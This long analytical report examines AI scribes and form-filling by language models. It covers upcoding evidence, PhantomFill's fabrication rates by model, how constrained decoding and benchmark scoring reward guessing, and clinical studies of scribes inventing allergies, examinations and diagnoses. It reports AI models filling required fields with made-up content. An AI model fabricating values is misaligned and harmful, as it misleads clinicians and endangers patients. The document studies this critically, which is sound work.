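Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports Riverside's explanation that doctors who write notes from memory forget some of what they did, and so never bill for it. The study that used actors with hidden recorders provides good independent evidence that doctors omit a lot, as it found far more omissions than false findings. A scribe that restored even half of the omissions would produce longer notes and some higher bills without inventing anything.

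Trilliant also favours this reading, but its argument against fraud is weaker. It says that because software follows rules, inflated coding across unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. But if several health systems buy a product whose default settings encourage the higher code, their bills will rise together without anyone intending fraud.

The strongest evidence for inflation comes from insurers, who have an obvious interest in finding it. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans. They singled out hospitals with fast growth in one diagnosis, anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At these hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions in three years, while transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2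 percent. Milder anaemia doesn't need a transfusion, so better recording of mild cases could produce the same pattern. These hospitals had also started at about half the other hospitals' rate of 7.9 percent, which suggests that they had been missing some cases, but they finished well above the other hospitals.

One insurer then audited the charts at a hospital system where the anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, diagnoses that met the criteria accounted for less than 4.7 percent of admissions. More complete recording of real cases could then explain only a small part of the rise, and most of it would be inflation. This doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the researchers had no data on which hospitals used AI and relied on the timing of the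 rise.

The insurers' association later estimated the cost of AI-assisted billing to its members at about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association replies that patients are sicker, citing a 5 percent rise in a standard index of severity between 2019 and 2024. Hospitals calculate that index from the same diagnosis codes that are in dispute, so the rise can't show which side is right.

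Some insurers have responded by cutting payments. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. This gives doctors with truly complex patients a new reason to write more. PHTI warns that such cuts may also hurt small and rural practices that never had a scribe.

Better evidence would have to come from the visit itself. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. To test the billing too, a coder who doesn't know whether the doctor used a scribe could assign a level from the recording and compare it with the bill. If scribes only capture more of the work, the extra diagnoses should be traceable to the recording or the test results, and the bills should match the coder's levels. The coder would also have to check whether the doctor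 addressed each problem. If a patient mentions an old back injury only in passing, a note that lists it is accurate, but a bill that counts it as a problem addressed is inflated.

The absence of extra denials in San Francisco can't replace such an audit, because an insurer that checks claims against notes will accept a claim that matches a false note. Claims data alone are not enough either. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) points out that researchers have no data in which individual cases of upcoding are labelled, and that common methods ignore under-coding in traditional Medicare. Randomly choosing which doctors get a scribe first would show whether scribes raise billing, and the recordings would show whether any increase was justified. But nobody can check the recordings afterwards if they weren't kept, and some scribe products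 don't keep them, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

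## Do language models invent values when a form requires them?

When a source document lacks the answer a form asks for, some language models enter a plausible value nearly every time. Others leave the field blank or refuse to fill in the form at all. One leading model entered made-up values almost only when the form gave it no way to report that the answer was missing. Doctors had a financial reason to record examinations they had skipped under Medicare's old rules, but language models have no such incentive.

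### Reactions that nobody could see

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) required thirteen models to describe how people had reacted to 40 social media posts. Each post came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any replies. Any description of the replies had to be invented, so a short program could score the completed forms without judging whether an answer was plausible.

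Every model received the same posts and the same question, and answered in three formats. The first was free text, where it could write a few sentences and explain that it had no replies to base an answer on. The second was a schema with an escape option in every field, which was "insufficient_evidence" in the closed lists and null elsewhere. The third was a schema with no escape option that required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

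Usman proposes two measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of answers that assert something concrete when the schema has no escape option. The escape utilization rate is 100 percent minus the share of invented answers when the schema has one. The table gives the share of answers with invented content in each format. The nine open-weight models in this test, which anyone can download and run, were fairly small.

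| Model | Free text | Schema with escape option | Schema without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B (open-weight) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 forms without an escape option, in none of the forms with one, and in one of 40 free-text answers. The difference between the forms without an escape option and the free-text answers is too large for chance to explain. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 91 to 100 percent for those forms and 0 to 13 percent for free text.

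Usman concludes that the form itself causes the inventions. That fits GPT-5.5 but not most of the other models. The nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in 91 percent of their free-text answers on average, so the required fields had little to add. Sonnet did slightly better with a form than without one. Haiku went the other way from GPT-5.5: it invented a reaction in about half of its free-text answers but refused all 40 required forms, explaining in prose why it could not fill them in honestly. (The free-text figures are a little less certain than the others, because a language model had to judge them. A second judge agreed with it 93 percent of the time.)

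The escape option worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus, whose utilization rates were 100 and 91 percent. Haiku's rate was 42 percent and Sonnet's was 10 percent. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B reached 40 percent and none of the others exceeded 8 percent. Usman writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the option, which overlooks Gemma 4 26B's result. The measure is also flawed because it subtracts only invented answers, so a reply that breaks the schema counts as a use of the escape option.

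### The closed list is the weak point

An answer counts as fabricated even if the model invented only one of its fields. Usman's second test shows which fields were responsible. Twenty customer support tickets gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the message itself read "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in free text or with an escape option, and something in every form without one:

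| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List of items | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available, much as the New York clinicians chose "N/A" for their patients' jobs. The closed list had no room for such a remark. Altogether the model invented 23 of 60 entries, or 38 percent, although its coerced fabrication rate was 100 percent. (The paper's abstract describes GPT-5.5 as quoting customers it never heard, which these counts contradict.)

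GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated" for one ticket that had a high priority and three earlier contacts. That is a sensible guess, like "retired" for an elderly patient, but anyone who later counts frustrated customers will assume the customer expressed frustration on the phone.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet replied in prose all 20 times, refusing to fill in the required form. Opus returned a small data object of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models had refused because evidence was missing, not out of general caution.

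Oddly, Sonnet described imaginary crowds in 90 percent of the forms but never an imaginary phone call. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have been trained to treat inventing one person's words as worse than summarising a crowd. Alternatively, a field that asks for a verbatim quote may make the missing evidence more obvious. Nobody has tested either explanation. Either way, a hospital can't use a model's good record on one kind of form to predict how it will behave on another.

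### Telling the model not to guess

Usman tried to prevent inventions by telling the models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when they had no data on reactions. This instruction cut inventions from 39 to 4 percent in an earlier version of the free-text task. But with required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models continued to invent reactions in every form.

The instruction did stop another open-weight model, phi-4, from inventing values. Its rate fell from 100 percent to zero because it entered null in every field. Opus's rate stayed steady. Usman ran only ten trials per model, so even a model that ignored the instruction in all ten might follow it up to about 28 percent of the time in a longer series. The results still suggest that a careful instruction written for free text may fail when developers later add a schema.

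Phi-4's use of null also depended on tolerant software, because the schema didn't permit null and a strict decoder would have blocked it. Refusals have a similar problem, since a program that expects a completed form will treat an explanation as an error. If somebody reads the error message, the refusal works like a clinician's phone call to say that the form doesn't fit the case. But if the program retries until an answer fits the schema, it will discard the refusals and keep the inventions. Opus refused 39 of 53 required forms about the posts and invented a reaction in seven, which such a program would accept.

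All these results come from one independent researcher, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The items are synthetic, in English and from two non-medical subjects, although Usman expects medical records to give the same result. The companies behind the four commercial models have since released newer ones. Usman ran those four through the companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions could only have made the models more careful, but they might equally well have included an instruction to finish the job.

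### How a decoder turns doubt into an answer

The way software enforces a schema may be part of the problem. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual method of enforcement, constrained decoding. At each step, a program checks which tokens would keep the answer valid under the schema, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and picks from the remaining tokens.

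Suppose an extraction agent reads a chart that never mentions smoking, and the form requires a smoking status. The figures here are an illustration, not a measurement:

| Value | Model's probability | Probability when the list lacks "not documented" |
|---|---|---|
| Not documented | 90% | – |
| Never-smoker | 6% | 60% |
| Former smoker | 3% | 30% |
| Current smoker | 1% | 10% |

The three permitted values share 10 percent of the original probability, so dividing each value's probability by 0.10 makes them add up to 100 percent. If the software picks at random in these proportions, it will record about 600 never-smokers, 300 former smokers and 100 current smokers in 1,000 such charts. If it always picks the most probable value, it will record 1,000 never-smokers. In both cases, the database will not show that 90 percent of the original probability was on outputs the form did not permit.

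Because the program works token by token, even the spelling of the options can matter. For a model that writes one letter at a time, "Not documented" and "Never-smoker" both start with the token N. The program permits N, so N keeps its full 96 percent. The program then blocks the "o" of "Not", which leaves only "Never-smoker". The result is 96, 3 and 1 percent instead of 60, 30 and 10. Real tokens are usually longer than a letter, so the size of this effect depends on how a particular model splits up words.

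Constrained decoding produces valid forms. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that it raised five small models' share of valid answers from between 79 and 93 percent to 100 percent. It fixed missing fields and values of the wrong type, but not failures to follow the instructions, such as leaving out a required step.

But blocked probabilities can't be the main explanation for Usman's results. GPT-5.5's 100 percent came from a schema that Usman requested in the prompt, so the model could have answered in prose, as Haiku did with the same request.

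Usman also reran the test on five open-weight models, using strict decoding that allowed an escape option. The models invented a reaction in all 200 forms. (The paper's text gives 203, but its table shows five models with 40 trials each.) None used the escape option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. The models must have assigned the invented values a higher probability than the escape option before the decoder ruled anything out.

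The models did choose "insufficient_evidence" twelve times for a less important field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that they avoid the option when choosing it would mean giving up an answer. This infers a motive from very little data, since nine of the twelve choices came from Qwen 2.5, three from Llama 3.1 and none from the other three models. A more ordinary explanation is that the models' training data contained many sentiment fields filled with "positive" or "negative" and few filled with "insufficient_evidence".

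### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of why models guess. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. The first is that a model starts by learning to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This part matters less for a form, where the answer should come from the document rather than the model's memory.

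The second part concerns the later training that turns such a model into a product, when developers tune it to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. The one that always guesses scores higher than the one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

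In the smoking example, if a correct answer scores one point and a blank scores zero, entering "never-smoker" has a 6 percent chance of being right and so averages 0.06 points, slightly better than a blank. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88 points, and guessing would score better than a blank only when the model was more than 50 percent sure. Hospitals that judge forms by their completion rate strengthen the incentive to guess, because a false entry then counts as much as a true one.

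This is a plausible but untested explanation of Usman's results. It could explain why models differ so much, since developers can score answers in different ways. Usman notes that within the Claude family the smallest model refused, the middle one invented values and the largest mostly refused, and infers that training matters more than size. But three models are a small sample, and Usman could not see how Anthropic had trained them.

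### What a correct blank is worth

If scoring drives the guessing, it matters how form-filling benchmarks treat fields that should stay empty. Two benchmarks published in 2026, both called *ExtractBench*, ask models to extract data from documents into a schema.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in *ExtractBench*. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first. Under their scoring rules, a system that returns null for a blank field gets full credit, and one that invents a value loses both precision (the share of its answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that it found). They call inventing values for blank fields the characteristic failure on dense forms, but they don't report a separate rate for it.

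Guessing can still raise a score under these rules when a field contains something the system can't read, because null and a wrong guess are scored the same and a guess might be right. Blank fields can also inflate a score. Some of the tax returns have schemas with more than 1,300 fields, many of them for schedules that the taxpayer did not attach. If 900 of 1,000 fields on a return were blank, a system that returned null for everything would score 90 percent. Similarly, if a veterans' clinic had entered zero for every patient, its entries would have matched most of the alcohol surveys.

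*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), from the company Contextual AI, separates hallucinations from omissions, which the other benchmark does not. It classes a value as a hallucination when the reference answer is null, and a missing value as an omission when the reference has one. Medical researchers separate false entries from omissions in the same way. But Ferguson and colleagues don't state how much credit a correct null earns or report a hallucination rate for any model. Most of their results concern whether the models could produce a valid file.

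Apple's benchmark goes the other way and requires something in every required field. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, test how well models extract data from images such as menus, charts and screenshots. Their prompt tells the model what to enter when an image doesn't contain a required value and the schema gives no default:

| Type of field | Value to enter |
|---|---|
| Free text | # |
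| Number | 0 |
| Yes or no | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |
| Closed list | The first value on the list |

The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate. For free text the two rules are compatible, because anyone can see that "#" is a placeholder. A database manager who knows the convention could also filter out the placeholder dates. But a zero, a "false" or the first value on a list looks like a real answer. In the CT request at the start of this reference, the only options for pregnancy were "pregnant" and "not pregnant", in that order. Under Apple's rule, a model reading a referral letter that didn't mention pregnancy would record the patient as pregnant.

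The benchmark scores such an entry as correct, because Feng and colleagues applied the rule to the reference answers as well. They also applied it to 114,000 examples for training models. In one experiment they trained a small model by trial and error, with this reward for each answer that was readable as data:

reward = α × (share of fields that match)²

α is 1 if the answer obeys the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. Suppose a form has ten required fields and the model reads nine correctly. If it enters the expected placeholder in the tenth, all ten match and the reward is 1. If it enters null where the schema doesn't permit null, nine match and the answer also breaks the schema, so the reward is 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648. Leaving the field blank is honest, but it reduces the reward by about a third. Feng and colleagues had the reasonable goal of teaching models to obey schemas, but a model trained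 this way also learns never to leave a required field empty.

Strict enforcement may also make entries slightly worse when the answer is available. Feng and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Google with the companies' enforced output modes and with a prompt alone. Under enforcement, all six matched the reference answers on fewer fields, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the prompt contained the placeholder rules that the reference answers followed. Ferguson and colleagues found mixed effects. On credit agreements, enforcement lowered GPT-5's score from 87 to 70 percent but slightly raised GPT-5.2's.

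### When the form is an action

An AI agent that uses other software must also fill in required fields. To look up the weather or book a room, it fills in the arguments of a function, such as a place and a date, and a program then carries out the request. Developers call this a tool call.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports examples from a standard test of tool calls. Enforcing the schema fixed calls that had failed because the model wrote prose or misspelled an argument's name, but not calls where the model chose the wrong value from several that the schema accepted. In one case, the model entered the wrong location instead of "Mariposa, CA". In another, it left out an optional city that it could have inferred.

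In these examples, a right answer existed and the model missed it, so they don't show how often an agent makes up a value that the user never supplied, such as a required date of birth on a web form. Usman's method would suit that question well. A researcher would remove one necessary detail from each request and count how often the agent asks for it, stops or fills something in. An invented value is riskier here than in a database entry because the software may act on it before anyone looks at it.

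### When the chart is silent

Hospitals already use language models to read charts. Pfeffer and Shah (2026) describe ChatEHR, a Stanford system that gives a model a patient's whole record over several years. It can run fixed tasks, such as watching for infections after surgery or abstracting charts (turning notes into structured data). Charts often lack the information these tasks require. Garfinkel's coders, for example, found that more than half of the files in one clinic had nothing on the patient's occupation.

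Some models invent missing values. Developers in Taiwan built a tool that drafted handover notes for nurses, and in early tests it sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record (*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). They rewrote the prompt to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded numbers directly. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable. They report no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the temperatures were wrong.

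A model can also report a normal finding that the clinician never recorded. In an evaluation of an AI adviser for African primary care clinics, reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4 percent (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Eight of the 50 contradicted the clinician's note. One of the eight stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note didn't mention hydration. A template that inserts "abdomen soft" by default produces the same kind of error. The 3.4 percent is a share of all responses, including many where the note had everything the model needed, so it doesn't show how often the model invents a finding when the note lacks one.

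The highest figure comes from summaries rather than form fields. Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York evaluated a tool from Epic, the record software company, in seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which summarises their preprint, they split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.8 percent of the statements as hallucinated.

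The detector makes mistakes. It disagreed with physicians on 3 percent of 295 statements, which came from only five summaries. If that error rate held for the remaining statements, the true share of hallucinated statements would be about 9 percent if every error was a false alarm, or about 15 percent if every error was a missed hallucination. When clinicians or researchers generated a summary a second time, the two versions also had the same meaning in only 38 percent of 385 pairs.

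The same evaluation found that the tool used an average of only 5.8 percent of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which seems too harsh because much of the text in hospital notes repeats earlier notes. Some selection is also deliberate. An earlier Epic tool in San Diego read only certain types of note and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary together (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*).

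But an escape option such as "not documented" may also be a false entry if the agent has read only part of the record. If it has read 6 percent of the notes, the patient's smoking history could be in the other 94 percent. The agent can truthfully report only that the notes it read don't mention smoking.

None of these clinical studies isolates the effect of the form. To do that, researchers would have to give a model the same chart, without the requested information, both with and without an escape option such as "unknown", as Usman did with posts and tickets. Charts suit this design because a program can delete every mention of smoking, for example, from a real record and leave the rest unchanged.

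### When the chart is wrong

A chart can also contain an answer that is out of date or was never true. The closest evidence comes from another team at Mount Sinai, which tested whether models would repeat false medical claims. They took real hospital discharge summaries and added one made-up recommendation to each, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet (HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026)). Across more than a million prompts, the models often repeated the false claims, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

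The models did worse with misinformation in realistic discharge notes than with the same kind of misinformation in social media conversations. Their error rate with the fake notes was 47%, according to Reuters' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). Mount Sinai reported in its own release that the team tested nine models, but Reuters reported 20.

Stale text is probably harder to detect than made-up advice. A model with medical knowledge might flag the claim that cold milk stops bleeding. But "stopping dobutamine" is medically plausible, even though it was true on Monday and false by Wednesday. To catch the error, an extraction agent would have to compare the dates of the notes with the drug orders and identify Thursday's note as a copy rather than a new observation.

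An escape option may not help here either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that answered questions from supplied passages. The form let them choose "answer" or "abstain", and one version of the prompt told them to abstain if the passage didn't contain enough information. According to the title, this approach failed when the passage was misleading. A misleading passage contains an answer, so an instruction about missing information doesn't obviously apply.

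Tests that compare an agent's entries with the source document would miss errors in the document itself. If the latest note wrongly states that staff have stopped the dobutamine, an agent that enters "stopped" has copied the note faithfully, and both versions of *ExtractBench* would mark the entry correct. Only the record of drugs given, or someone at the bedside, could show that the patient is still receiving the drug.

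## What do AI scribes write where the conversation gave them nothing?

When a conversation leaves out a detail, some AI scribes invent a plausible one, such as a patient's name, a calendar date or a set of examination findings. Some of the inventions that researchers have counted concern allergies and medicines. Nobody knows what share of gaps scribes fill this way, because researchers haven't counted the gaps left empty.

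### From speech to headings

A scribe works from a conversation rather than a chart. It records the visit, turns the speech into text, and labels who said what. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one such system, which Singapore General Hospital built around OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some commercial products also fetch patient information from the electronic record before they start. The vendor Suki's scribe does this, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025). In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, five of the six products took about a minute to write up a 15-minute visit.

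An AI scribe's note usually has fixed headings. The scribe in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* had to follow an accreditation board's list, which included the main complaint, its history, past illnesses and operations, allergies, medication, social history, family history, physical examination, diagnosis and plan. A short visit about a sore knee is unlikely to cover all of these. The microphone may also miss an answer, or the clinician may examine the knee without describing it aloud.

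These examples come from a 2026 test of three commercial scribes. The headings are typical ones, added here for illustration.

| Heading | What the conversation contained | What a scribe wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | An inaudible name | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Onset | "Started yesterday" | A calendar date |
| Allergies | An inaudible answer | Aspirin allergy |
| Examination | A telephone call, so no examination | A description of the rash as an examination finding |
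| Tests | A heart tracing (ECG) still to be booked | ECG performed in clinic today |

A heading constrains a model less than a closed list does, because the model can write anything under it, including "not examined". In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 similarly wrote that no quote was available. So when a scribe invents an examination, the form has usually not forced it to.

### One note in three

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) counted the errors in notes that three AI scribes, called A, B and C, wrote from 142 consultations. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of its commercial products for the count. No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations were British recordings of real clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two versions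 of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all the notes (95 percent confidence interval, 27.0 to 35.6). Different searches often found the same error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 findings in a random sample, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another.

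The 31.3 percent is not an estimate for any real clinic. It depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the notes, the share with at least one failure ranged from 28 to 97 percent under different review standards. The figure also depends on the consultations, and was 43 percent for the British recordings and 14 percent for ten scenarios that one researcher wrote without knowing about the traps planted in the other thirty.

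These are the findings closest to form-filling, along with the largest group, which concerns allergies and medication:

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | 19 | 40 | 52 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 10 | 45 | 38 |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into dates | 44 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
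| Telephone history written up as examination | 42 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 13 |

The scribes can't be ranked fairly from the product columns, because Scribe A wrote twice as many notes as the others and worked from transcripts, while B and C worked from audio.

None of the products had a patient record. In a clinic, the record would often supply the patient's name and sex, so some of the 93 identity findings would probably not occur. But the scribes wrote some strange things without it. One called a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman".

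The dates are a weaker case. When a patient said that the pain had started yesterday, Scribe C wrote "August 9, 2026", counting back from the day the researchers played the recording. This is reasonable if a scribe knows the date of the visit. The note that turned "last December" into December 2025 is harder to excuse, because that year contradicted the patient's stated age.

Excluding the invented identities and the dates worked out from words like "yesterday" lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8 percent. Fox and colleagues warn that this isn't the rate for a scribe connected to a health record either. A record might not prevent all of the excluded errors, and it might prevent some of those still counted.

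### Examinations over the telephone

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. The scribe may not have invented the description, since a patient can describe a rash over the phone, but putting it under "examination" will lead readers to believe, falsely, that a clinician saw the rash. In another consultation, the note listed a temperature that the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements, and recorded it as an implausible 13.7°C.

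The 42 findings of this type represent only about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues could not reliably tell which of their other consultations were remote, so we don't know how many telephone notes correctly lacked an examination. Thirteen errors in 15 such notes would be far more serious than 13 in 200.

Scribe A never made this mistake, but in 22 consultations it left out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. The researchers attribute those omissions to its note format. A format that requires less information could explain both results, since a scribe with no examination section can't fill one in falsely. This is a guess, because the researchers did not publish the notes, and the difference between transcripts and audio could also matter.

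Planned tests recorded as done are a different problem, because the test did come up in the conversation but the scribe changed its status. A similar group of 14 findings includes an offered choice between two antibiotics that was recorded as two prescriptions. Of the 46 findings in these two groups, 44 were graded "critical", meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected themselves and chose a wrist brace, but Scribe A recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

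A reader of the note can't distinguish any of these from a doctor's false entry. A clinician who reads that an ECG was done won't order one, whether a tired colleague or a language model wrote the entry.

### Is the empty heading to blame?

Doctors who use templates often record findings for steps they skipped. If empty sections have the same effect on AI scribes, they should invent the most content for sections the visit barely covered. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial products the same eight acted consultations and a standard template with four headings. As an example of invented content, they cite a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain, which is the same kind of unsupported entry that doctors make in a review of systems.

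Four of the seven products also supplied a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, all in the same consultation about a prostate problem. The diagnosis was typically benign enlargement of the prostate. The clinician in the consultation about a rash was also unsure of the diagnosis, but no product supplied one. A gap under "assessment" therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a product add a diagnosis. The gap may also need an obvious answer, as "retired" was for elderly patients in New York.

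Another result counts against a simple version of the theory, in which scribes invent content to bring their notes up to a set length. Each product wrote summaries of roughly the same length however long the visit was, so a five-minute consultation about headaches produced about as much text as an eleven-minute one about diarrhoea. Yet the headache notes had the fewest errors of all, with a median of zero. The clinician in that consultation was clear about the diagnosis and the treatment. Eight consultations are thin evidence, but they suggest that an unclear conversation is more likely to produce errors than a short one.

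Scribes also record advice that nobody gave during the visit. In one consultation in the census, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C's note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the note from one real visit included advice on substance abuse, which the physician had not discussed. The physician rated the risk to the patient as negligible, but a later reader who sees the advice in the record may see no need to give it.

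The clearest example of an invented field comes from a tool that processed documents rather than conversations. Fortune (2025) reviewed a record from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in which an AI tool had invented a diabetes diagnosis, a list of medicines with doses, and chest pain for a patient. It gave the source document's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with a postcode that doesn't exist. Those look like placeholder values from a sample form. Unlike "N/A" or a full stop, a made-up postcode will pass any check of format alone.

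AI scribes invent content for sections the visit didn't cover, but no study shows that the heading causes it. To test this, researchers would have to run the same recordings through the same scribe with and without an examination heading and compare the notes. Fox and colleagues have released their prompts and software, so another team could use their method to check the notes.

### Errors reach the medicines

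Emergency doctors' unsupported examination entries were mostly about parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Unfortunately, AI scribes' errors don't seem to follow the same pattern.

The patient whose note contained the aspirin allergy had come about chest pain. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Other notes from the census replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with the blood-pressure drug nifedipine, and the skin cream Cetraben with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had prescribed. Another recorded a new prescription but omitted the patient's answer to the question about allergies.

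This difference makes sense because a doctor chooses what to skip, usually what seems unimportant, while a scribe's mistakes depend more on what the microphone picked up and how people phrased things. A patient can mumble the name of a drug as easily as a trivial detail. Draper and colleagues suggest that answers such as "no, no, no, no, yes" may have caused some of the errors in their test.

Still, the census can't show that errors are concentrated in important details, because Claude Opus 5 discarded 7,780 of the 13,678 possible errors as not important enough before the reviewers saw them. The rest were bound to look serious. If a scribe also made hundreds of trivial mistakes about patients' hobbies, this method would mostly have left them out.

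Two studies avoid part of this problem by having doctors grade each error. Draper and colleagues found that 18.8 percent of inventions were very relevant to the patient's care or worse, compared with 5.3 percent of omissions. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians rated the inventions in 9 of 41 notes (22 percent) as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected them, compared with the omissions in 7 of 64 notes (11 percent). The serious inventions included a diagnosis of diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, but most inventions were milder.

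*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to fill in simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 entries wrong, about 2 percent. The errors included eight wrong drug names, eight mistakes in a drug's strength or form, and nine wrong dates of birth. In one record, the scribe entered an allergy to prawns as "nil known".

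None of these studies separated errors about the reason for the visit from other errors, as Berdahl and colleagues did for emergency doctors. The evidence shows that readers can't rely on a scribe's draft to be right about the reason for the visit, but it doesn't show whether those parts are more or less accurate than the rest.

Patients have found similar errors in their own records. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for NHS patients, published its findings on scribes in July 2026, and newspapers reported them at the end of August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe that dropped "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another summary included an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed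 nor discussed.

These cases show that such errors reach patients, but not how often. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports 44 stories from people who chose to respond. Healthwatch also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults, but it asked about attitudes and awareness rather than errors. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware of a scribe being used. Some may have had one without knowing, and they would have had no reason to blame it for a mistake in their notes. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

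### More omissions than inventions

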